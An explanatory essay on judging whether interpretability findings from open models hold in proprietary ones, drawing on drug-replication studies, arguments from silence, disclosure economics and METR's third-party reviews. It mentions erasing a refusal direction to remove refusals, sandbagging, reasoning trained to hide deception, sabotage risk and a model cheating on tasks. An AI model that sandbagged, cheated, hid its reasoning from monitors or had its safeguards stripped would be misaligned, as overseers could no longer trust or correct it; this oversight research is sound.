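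The meaning of "confirmed" was less clear. Amgen used additional experimental models because a drug programme needs findings that hold beyond the narrow conditions of one paper, so some of the findings it failed to confirm may have been correct under those conditions. Bayer asked whether published data matched its own and whether a project could continue, so its percentage measures something different from Amgen's. The two percentages also may not be fully independent, because about 70% of Bayer's projects were in cancer research, and Begley and Ellis acknowledge that some of the studies might overlap with Amgen's 53.

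Bayer's researchers conceded that their data set was small and that other laboratories might fail to reproduce their results too. They stressed that they were reporting a lack of reproducibility, not fraud.

### How scientists reacted

Alberts and Kamb recall that the Amgen report shocked the academic community. Three weeks after it appeared, a critic at Science-Based Medicine expressed amazement that two experienced scientists could be amazed at how messy science is. The critic was complaining about the report's tone and did not dispute its 11% figure. A reader who already expected most new findings to fail would have found that figure easier to believe.

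Amgen's claim reached policymakers even though nobody outside the company could verify it. In slides that the White House (2014) made public, Begley presented irreproducibility as a systemic problem driven by incentives, such as journals' preference for simple, compelling stories. He also cited Bayer to argue that Amgen's experience was not unique.

In 2013, the nonprofit Center for Open Science then launched the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology to collect evidence that people could inspect. It picked 50 high-profile papers, named them, and hired independent laboratories to repeat experiments from them. Of the first five completed studies, two substantially reproduced the original results, two gave uninterpretable results, and one did not reproduce the original results. Erkki Ruoslahti, an author of the paper that failed to replicate, responded that at least ten other laboratories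 had validated his findings. Mullard, who reported these results, added that the project had cut its plans to about 30 studies because replication cost more than expected.

Ruoslahti could reply because he knew that the failed replication concerned his paper. Amgen did not publicly name the 47 papers it could not confirm, so the scientists who wrote them had no such chance, at least in public. We also cannot use the public project to check Amgen's 11% confirmation rate, because nobody outside Amgen knows whether it tested the same papers, and the project's five studies would be too few in any case.

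In 2016, Amgen partly answered the objection by publishing three replication studies on a new channel of *F1000Research*, an open publishing platform. The channel required thorough reporting of methods and access to the source data. Announcing the channel, Alberts and Kamb said it would publish both confirming and non-confirming results. Outside experts would review each study in public, and the original authors could respond. Alberts and Kamb do not say whether the three studies concerned any of the original 53 papers.

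Kamb said that Amgen had often failed to reproduce academic studies but had published little about it earlier because ordinary peer review took too much time and effort, according to a news story excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Scientists concerned about irreproducibility welcomed the channel but weren't sure it would catch on. BioCentury's *Changing the channel* (2016) reported that some academics were starting to bristle at the intrusion.

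### Where the comparison with drug research fails

Amgen did not disclose which papers it had tested. If it had named them, any laboratory with enough money could in principle have obtained the same kinds of cells, animals and reagents and repeated the work. An AI developer usually has to name the finding it is confirming, but it keeps the model secret. To let others repeat its work, it would have to give outside researchers white-box access to the model, which is a much larger concession than publishing 53 titles.

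The drug companies were also mostly reporting that findings had failed. Pursuing a drug target can cost hundreds of millions of euros, so they had a strong reason to check published results first. An AI developer has a similar reason to get the answer right if it relies on a probe to detect misuse, but not if it only wants to cite an interesting finding in an announcement.

Amgen and Bayer did better than AI developers in one respect, because they reported how many findings they had tested. Amgen reported confirming 6 of 53, though it didn't say which 6. No AI developer appears to have published a comparable count of the open-model findings it has tested in its own systems. Without one, an outsider can't tell a developer that checked five findings and confirmed all five from one that checked fifty and reported only five favorable results.

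A failed check is also weaker evidence against the original finding in interpretability than in drug research. When Amgen couldn't reproduce a finding even with the original researchers' help, the failure cast doubt on the finding itself. If Anthropic looked for Llama's refusal direction in Claude and found nothing, Arditi and colleagues could still be entirely right about Llama. Findings that held up when Bayer checked them also tended to hold in other experimental models, but Chlenski and colleagues' comparisons give little reason to expect the details of a mechanism to carry over as reliably between language models.

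Time and staffing are a weaker excuse for an AI developer than for Bayer, whose validation projects lasted 6 to 12 months on average, with some taking the equivalent of three or four full-time employees. A developer with working interpretability tools could probably test for a refusal direction in a small fraction of that time. Writing up the result and checking it for security risks would take longer, but the developer could publish the number of versions it tried, the number that succeeded and the results for random directions without releasing any weights.

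## What a developer's silence tells

An outsider who wants to know whether a finding holds in Claude or GPT-6 Astra will usually find no statement about it, and can't tell from the silence which of four things happened. The developer may never have run the check. It may have run one and got an unclear result, for example if steering made the model refuse but also write gibberish. It may have looked carefully and found nothing. Or it may have found the mechanism and kept quiet, perhaps because a published refusal direction would help anyone who stole the weights.

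A developer's silence has several possible explanations, and an outsider who could tell them apart would draw very different conclusions. Suppose she starts with a 0.5 probability that a mechanism is present in the developer's system, and the developer's check detects it 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 20% of the time when it is absent. If the developer never ran the check, she should stay at 0.5, and a muddled result should leave her close to that. A negative result should lower her estimate to 0.2, and a withheld positive should raise it to 0.8. If she knows only that the developer has said nothing, she has to estimate how likely each explanation is and take the weighted average of these numbers.

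### The argument from silence

Historians often use arguments from silence, concluding that an event probably didn't happen because a source who should have mentioned it did not. Such an argument works only if the source would have known about the event and would have said so. The same reasoning would conclude that Claude has no refusal direction because Anthropic hasn't announced one. This assumes that Anthropic would have found the direction if it existed and would have announced it, and both assumptions are doubtful.

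The philosopher Timothy McGrew put the argument into probabilities in 2014. As Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains, McGrew splits it into three questions. If the event $H$ happened, how likely is it that the source noticed it ($N$), that he then recorded it ($R$), and that the record survived and reached today's historians ($S$)? The probability of a mention is roughly the product:

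$$P(\text{mention} \mid H) \approx P(N \mid H) \times P(R \mid H, N) \times P(S \mid H, N, R)$$

If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, so the source would be silent about a real event 27% of the time. If he would never mention an event that didn't happen, his silence raises the probability that it didn't happen from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.27), or 0.79. If each factor is instead 0.67, the probability rises only to 0.59. So even when a source is more likely than not to pass each of the three tests, his silence can be weak evidence.

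Even if what a company publishes on the web seems sure to survive, an outsider still has to find it. The developer might confirm a finding in a footnote to a long system card, an interview or a comment thread. An outsider who has read only the announcements may miss the confirmation and think the developer has said nothing.

The argument is weaker still when the silence is second-hand. Milstead's main example comes from Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John as we have them. Cassels had to rely on Eusebius, a later church historian, who discussed Papias's writings without mentioning that he knew either Gospel. For evidence of that knowledge to reach us, both men had to notice it, record it and have their records survive, which makes six factors. Even if each factor has a probability of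 0.95, the silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels from 0.5 to only about 0.79. At 0.6 each, it hardly changes it. An outsider makes the same kind of argument if she concludes that there are no confirmations from developers because a review article lists none.

Some silences are much more informative than others. In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) asks why archaeologists rely on missing evidence when most scientists distrust it. In the 1930s, the archaeologist Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell in Palestine, which scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai. She found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, which convinced many scholars that the battle the Bible describes there had not happened. A larger dig thirty years later confirmed the gap. By contrast, the coelacanth, an ancient fish, disappears from the fossil record 66 million years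 ago, but people found it alive in the twentieth century.

A lack of broken pottery is better evidence that there was no town than a lack of fossils is that there were no fish, because towns leave a lot of broken pottery and very few fish leave fossils. Wallach takes the general condition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. To infer that something is false from a lack of evidence, you must be able to say that you would have good evidence by now if it were true. An outsider can rarely say this about a developer's internal checks, because a developer can run one without leaving a public trace.

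The two conditions are closer to being met when a developer reports a measurement in some cases and omits it in others. Peiris's complaint about the missing emotion vectors in the Mythos Preview system card is an example. Anthropic could easily have known the result, so the first condition is mostly met, but it might have left the result out for lack of space. If Anthropic has never mentioned an obscure circuit that someone found in Gemma last month, neither condition is close to being met.

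### Why silence can reveal bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions a company cannot hide bad news about its products by keeping quiet.

Suppose five developers each use a probe to detect misuse of their models. The probes catch 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of misuse. Each developer knows its own figure, can publish it for free and cannot lie about it. Customers know all this except which figure belongs to which developer. Every developer wants customers to think well of its probe.

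1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each probe catches the average, 70%. The developers at 80% and 90% do better by publishing.
2. Customers now know that the silent developers are at 50%, 60% and 70%, an average of 60%. The one at 70% does better by publishing.
3. The remaining average is 55%, so the developer at 60% publishes as well.
4. Only the developer at 50% is still silent, and customers can work out its figure.

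When a question has only two answers, such as whether a finding holds, every developer with the welcome answer announces it, so customers can treat silence as the unwelcome answer. Economists call this process unravelling, and here it takes a single step.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if publishing harms the developer, for instance because competitors learn something from it. Suppose publishing hurts each developer as much as a 12-point drop in its customers' estimate. The developer at 90% still publishes, since 78 is better than the overall average of 70. The others then average 65, so the developer at 80% publishes too, since 68 is better than 65. The remaining three average 60, so the developer at 70% stays silent, since publishing would leave it with only 58. Customers who hear nothing can infer that a developer's probe is below 80%, but it may still be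 fairly good.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also fails if a company may have nothing to disclose. In an example where publication is free again, there are ten developers, two at each figure, and only one of each pair has measured its probe. The five that haven't measured can't publish, and their average is 70%. The informed developers at 80% and 90% publish. The eight silent developers then average about 66%, so the informed developer at 70% publishes too. The informed developer at 60% stays silent, because the seven remaining silent developers still average about 66% and customers can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test.

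Silence lowered the customers' estimate from 70% to 50% when unravelling was complete, but in this last case it lowers the estimate only to 66%. Dye's exception corresponds to the historians' first condition, that the source would have known, and Verrecchia's corresponds to the second, that the source would have said so.

Both exceptions apply to internal checks of open-model findings. A developer has no general duty to test what outsiders find in Llama, and publishing a result takes staff time, may need a security review, and may reveal something about the model to competitors. Unravelling also requires readers to know which answer the developer would prefer to give. That is clear for the probes but not for the refusal direction, because confirming the refusal direction in Claude would make Anthropic's interpretability work look successful but Claude's safeguards look fragile.

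### What people infer from silence

Even where the theory's conditions hold, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a two-player game. The sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Revealing the number was free and the receiver knew that the sender knew it, so in theory the sender would stay silent only if the number was 1.

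Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but they withheld more than the theory predicts. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to guess generously withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. A company can therefore hide moderately bad news if its audience is not sceptical enough of silence. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand silence.

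*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) found people better at this. Its 325 British participants read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament with no role in finance. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. In half the dialogues, the question was whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, so the politician would have liked to answer yes. In the other half, the question was whether they had worsened its debt.

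Participants moved toward the answer the politician would have been reluctant to give. They moved further when the silent politician was the minister, who was more likely to know, and when lying was illegal. Young and colleagues had asked a separate group how informed, biased and constrained they thought each politician was, and used these estimates in a Bayesian model. The model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variance in the average answers to the eight dialogues.

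The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because people can reason well from wrong assumptions about how much others conceal. Young and colleagues compared people's conclusions with what followed from other people's assumptions, while Jin and colleagues could compare guesses with the numbers that senders had actually hidden. In Jin and colleagues' game, the receivers' guesses fit their stated beliefs, but many receivers guessed wrong because those beliefs were mistaken.

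Feedback would be hard to get about AI developers. An outsider who takes Anthropic's silence about a finding as a sign that it fails in Claude will probably never learn whether she was right. She could also be too suspicious, which is the opposite of the error Jin and colleagues' receivers made. Suspicion was justified in their experiment because the sender always knew the number, but a developer often has no result to hide.

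Young and colleagues' politician was also ignoring a direct question. A researcher could ask Anthropic in public whether erasing one direction stops Claude from refusing. If an employee who would know the answer declined to give it, the researcher would learn more than she does from silence when nobody has asked. But Anthropic might have a policy of not discussing safeguards, in which case the employee would decline whatever the answer was.

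### A worked example

Suppose a developer's check has the error rates given earlier: it detects 80% of the findings that hold in the developer's model and gives false positives for 20% of those that don't. The developer checks 30% of open-model findings, publishes half of its positive results and never publishes a negative one. There are 200 findings, and 100 of them hold in its model.

The developer checks 60 findings, of which 30 hold in its own system. Its checks give 24 true positives and 6 false positives, and it publishes half of each. It says nothing about the other 185 findings, for the following reasons.

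| Reason for the silence | Findings | How many hold | Share that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 140 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Checked, negative result | 30 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Checked, positive result withheld | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |
| All silent findings | 185 | 88 | 0.48 |

Silence lowers the outsider's probability from 0.50 to 0.48, mainly because the developer never looked at three quarters of the findings it is silent about. (For simplicity, the check here always gives a clear answer. Muddled results would move the total even closer to 0.50.)

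Now suppose the developer checks 95% of findings and publishes 95% of its positive results. It is silent about roughly 110 of the 200 findings, and it got negative results for 95 of those. An outsider who hears nothing about a finding should lower her probability that it holds in the developer's system to about 0.25, nearly as far as if the developer had published a negative result.

The general formula allows for a developer that publishes some negative results. As before, $c$ is the share of findings it checks, and $t$ and $f$ are the rates of true and false positives. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the shares of positive and negative results it publishes. The likelihood ratio of silence, for use in Bayes' rule, is

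$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid H)}{P(\text{silence} \mid \neg H)} = \frac{1 - c\,[\,p_+ t + p_-(1-t)\,]}{1 - c\,[\,p_+ f + p_-(1-f)\,]}$$

The incentive can also favor publishing negative results. Suppose outsiders find a weakness in several open models, such as a direction that disables every safeguard at once. A developer would much rather announce that its model lacks this direction than admit that it has one. If the developer checks 30% of such findings and publishes only half of the reassuring negative results, its silence slightly raises the probability that its model has the weakness.

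| Share checked | Positives published | Negatives published | Belief after silence, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 95% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0% | 50% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0% | 95% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the developer publishes positive and negative results equally often, and its silence has no effect, because the numerator and denominator of the formula both reduce to $1 - cp$ when $p_+ = p_- = p$. Silence is informative only if the developer is more likely to publish one answer than the other. An outsider who thinks Anthropic is equally likely to prefer either answer about the refusal direction should therefore hardly change her mind when she hears nothing.

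These rates are invented, and an outsider doesn't know a developer's real ones. But she can get a rough idea of how much its silence could matter from how often it speaks. If $E$ is a published confirmation and the developer never publishes negatives, her prior has to equal the average of what she would believe in the two cases:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{silence})\,P(H \mid \text{silence})$$

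When a developer seldom confirms findings, its silence about one more gives outsiders little information. In the first example the developer confirmed 15 of 200 findings, or 7.5%, and a confirmation raised the outsider's probability that a finding held from 0.5 to 0.8. Silence lowered it only to 0.476, since 0.5 = 0.075 × 0.8 + 0.925 × 0.476. Even if the developer's confirmations were never wrong, silence would lower her probability only to 0.46.

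An average rate can mislead if the developer treats some findings differently. For example, a developer is much more likely to have checked for the refusal direction than for a minor circuit found in Gemma, so its silence about the refusal direction is more informative in principle. But a security team might ask colleagues not to publish a positive result about the refusal direction, and if one is being withheld, the silence should raise an outsider's probability that the finding holds rather than lower it.

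Silence from several developers can be stronger evidence than silence from one. Suppose a mechanism exists either in all large proprietary models or in none, and five developers behave like the one in the first example. Each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.97, or about 0.91. If the five decide independently whether to check and publish, their silences together lower the probability that the mechanism exists from 0.5 to 0.38. In practice, developers share many reasons for not commenting on academic papers, so the true effect is probably smaller.

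### Ten checks and four reports

Selective publication can distort the overall picture even when every report is true. Suppose a developer checks ten open-model findings, four hold in its model, and it reports only those four. An outsider who uses the reports to estimate how often open-model findings transfer would see four successes and no failures, and would estimate a rate of 100% when the real one is 40%.

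The mistake also affects how she judges the next finding. Suppose the developer publishes a new confirmation with a likelihood ratio of 4. If she knows that 40% of findings transfer, she should raise her probability from 0.4 to 0.73. If the four reports have persuaded her to start at 0.9, she will end at 0.97. She will then think there is a 3% chance that the finding doesn't transfer, when the chance is 27%, even though she has read the new confirmation correctly.

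Suppose a developer states that four open-model findings hold in its own systems. If a reader knew that the developer had checked ten findings and published every success, she could infer that the other six had failed and correct for the selection.

If the check is imperfect, some of the reports will also be wrong. Suppose it detects 80% of the findings that hold and wrongly confirms 20% of those that don't. If four out of ten findings hold, the check would produce an average of 3.2 correct positives and 1.2 false ones. The apparent transfer rate would still be 100%, but about a quarter of the reports would be mistaken.

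### Antidepressant trials

Nobody outside a developer can count the internal checks it ran but didn't publish. In drug research, outsiders have been able to count unpublished trials. Companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. They must specify their methods in advance and later submit the results with the raw data, so the FDA knows about trials that never appear in a journal.

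In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these records to find trials missing from the journals. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for an article on each trial. They searched databases and review articles, contacted the manufacturers, and finally sent them certified letters with a deadline. They found no publication for 23 of the trials.

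| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. Positive trials were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment.

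Missing trials account for only about half of this gap. The FDA had judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, so leaving out 23 trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%. Presenting 11 others as positive raised it to 94%.

In those 11 articles, the main result the company had named in advance was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of the articles omitted the original main result and two gave it less prominence. A developer could similarly look for a circuit from an open model, fail to find it, and report that the finding "holds" because the two models behave alike. This is worse than reporting only the four successes out of ten attempts, because a reader who believes the report will be wrong about that particular finding.

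The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Their average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations according to the journals and 0.31 according to the FDA's data, so selective reporting inflated it by 32%. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, published trials averaged 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.15. All 12 drugs still did better than placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled each drug's trials, so doctors who trusted the journals were overestimating drugs that did work.

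These numbers also show how informative silence can be when its conditions hold. A doctor who learned from the FDA's records that a trial had taken place should have given it a 51% chance of being positive. If she then searched for an article about it and found none, she should have lowered that to about 4%, since only 1 of the 23 unpublished trials was positive. She would have known that the company had a result, which an outsider usually doesn't know about an AI developer. Without the records, she wouldn't have known that a trial was missing.

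Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. This uncertainty doesn't arise when a developer publishes on its own website, because no journal can reject the results. Turner and colleagues also ignored articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared in those articles. They studied only antidepressants, so their percentages don't show how often AI developers withhold results.

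Reporting later improved. In a follow-up on newer antidepressants, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that companies had published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones in agreement with the FDA's conclusions, compared with 3 of the 36 negative or questionable trials in the earlier study. Someone who read only the journals would still have got too favourable a picture of the newer drugs.

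## How third parties have checked developers' private statements

A developer that won't release its weights can still let an outsider check some of what it says. It might:

- answer her written questions in confidence
- show her unredacted documents and let her interview staff
- give her an office and roughly the access that an employee has
- let her run experiments on the model's activations

The best-documented examples come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has tried all of these methods except, apparently, experiments on activations. It accepts no payment for the work, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. METR mostly studies whether models are dangerous, not whether a finding from Llama holds in Claude. But both questions depend on facts that only the developer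 can see, so METR's reviews are a good guide to how much an outsider can check.

### The assurance checklist

METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. One worry was that the model might deliberately do badly on tests, so METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely.

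Reading a model's reasoning is a useful check only if the reasoning accurately reflects the model's thinking. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 not to write down suspicious plans, not finding any would be little evidence that the model had none, and METR couldn't have learned about such training through an API. METR therefore sent OpenAI an assurance checklist, a list of assertions about a model and its training that an outside evaluator asks the developer to confirm. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test scores and its monitoring of the reasoning were not misleading.

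Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a forum comment that METR had redacted details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of GPT-5's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. He also clarified that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's system card covers several models under the name GPT-5, so a reader could easily have applied the result to the wrong one.

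METR sent Anthropic a similar checklist of assertions soon afterwards and printed it in full in the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could go wrong if it were false |
|---|---|
| No training silently reduced the model's abilities in autonomy or AI research | Test scores would be too low |
| The model doesn't do especially large amounts of computation between visible tokens | It could plan without writing the plan down |
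| Anthropic did not directly train the reasoning to look acceptable, or penalise it for mentioning deception | Innocent-looking reasoning would prove little |
| Nobody saw the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, despite monitoring that should have caught it | A low score could be a deliberate one |
| METR's access was enough to get roughly the best performance seen inside the company | METR would miss abilities that Anthropic knew about |
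| Researchers knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities | METR might not have asked the right question |

A checklist avoids some of the problems with a one-sentence confirmation. The evaluator chooses the wording, so the developer can't just say it found "the same thing", and she will notice if it skips an item. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. An item about the refusal direction might read: "Erasing one direction removed at least half of refusals on prompts not used to find it." If the developer confirmed this, the evaluator would know what it was claiming, but she would still have to trust that the result was true.

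### METR's review of the sabotage report

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous misbehaviour that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and its proposed redactions. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside group that had tested an early version of Opus 4.

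Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR asked for more detail on five points, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had reported a problem with the risk report. Anthropic answered some in writing and others on calls.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in public. METR applied four tests.

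| Test | The question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research, all marked where they occurred |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons sound? | Yes: the passages could help people misuse the models or help competitors |
| Balance | Do those reasons outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes, on balance |
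| Materiality | Does any removed passage affect METR's assessment? | Only those on how Opus 4 and 4.1 differ from each other and from an earlier model |

The materiality test is the most useful for a reader who can't see the redacted text. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the material passages, and the final report describes the kind of evidence they contained. A reviewer could apply the same test to a claim about a mechanism. If Anthropic published a refusal experiment but removed the layer number, METR could confirm that the number existed and that the conclusion didn't depend on it.

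Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was relevant to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. METR thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without ever writing about them, but it still agreed that the overall risk was low.

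METR has said that its questions exposed miscommunication within Anthropic about training, which suggests that the wrong answer Anthropic gave an outside reviewer in writing was an honest mistake, made even though the company had the records. A podcast remark about the refusal direction has probably had much less scrutiny than that answer, so an outsider should allow for honest errors even if she trusts the speaker.

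METR also tried to check the answers against employees' knowledge. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence that there were none. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of how much computation a model's training would have taken with a fixed set of algorithms. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its practices would not have reliably stopped a developer from gaming the review.

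The review still improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, but it changed nothing and agreed to link to the review.

### Reviews in 2026

In its next large exercise, METR examined whether AI agents used inside four participating developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, might act against the companies' wishes (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information, including how staff used the models. METR wrote a private report for each company. In its announcement, which Backlist reposted as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR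 explained that the companies could decide which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

OpenAI had more power over the review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

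METR's measurements of Sol were unusually hard to interpret, so it relied partly on what OpenAI told it. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts in which Sol cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said none of these estimates was robust. It concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

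METR has disagreed with a developer that gave it private access. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the small sample and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on. The private material behind METR's judgment consisted of five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

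A reviewer who sees the private text can also tell the public when the published wording is too confident. Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

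METR's deepest access so far also led to the heaviest redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and studying data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this because its agreement let it reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

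Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That judgment matters a great deal because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

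The terms of these reviews have varied widely.

| Review | The developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose | METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text |
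| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it | METR kept its conclusions and tone |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit METR's summary | METR (2026) signed off on the final text |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any private information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies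 they assess.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, has gone furthest. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

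Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

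It is too early to judge how well embedding evaluators works. McCandlish wrote that METR's November assessment had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators. In October, UA.News reported that OpenAI had promised to introduce its own version. The closest match in METR's *Updates* is a three-week exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts this exercise toward its pledge.

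For a claim about a mechanism, the most important question is whether METR may examine Claude's activations, and none of these accounts clearly answers it. Anthropic's own teams study activations before releasing a model, so the company has the tools. But NDTV's version of the Reuters story lists model architecture as off limits, while the earlier version in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only "certain model architecture details". The difference matters because raw activations reveal some of the architecture. The number of entries in a vector gives the model's width, and a set of vectors from every layer also shows its depth. If Anthropic enforced a complete ban on sharing architecture, METR could not handle raw activations, though it might still be able to submit a test and receive the scores.

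### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors should be able to do far more than query a model. An auditor limited to queries can prove that a failure exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't prove that no such prompt exists, because there are far too many to try. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can search for failures more efficiently, train the model further to see whether suppressed abilities return, and look for evidence that a failure can't happen.

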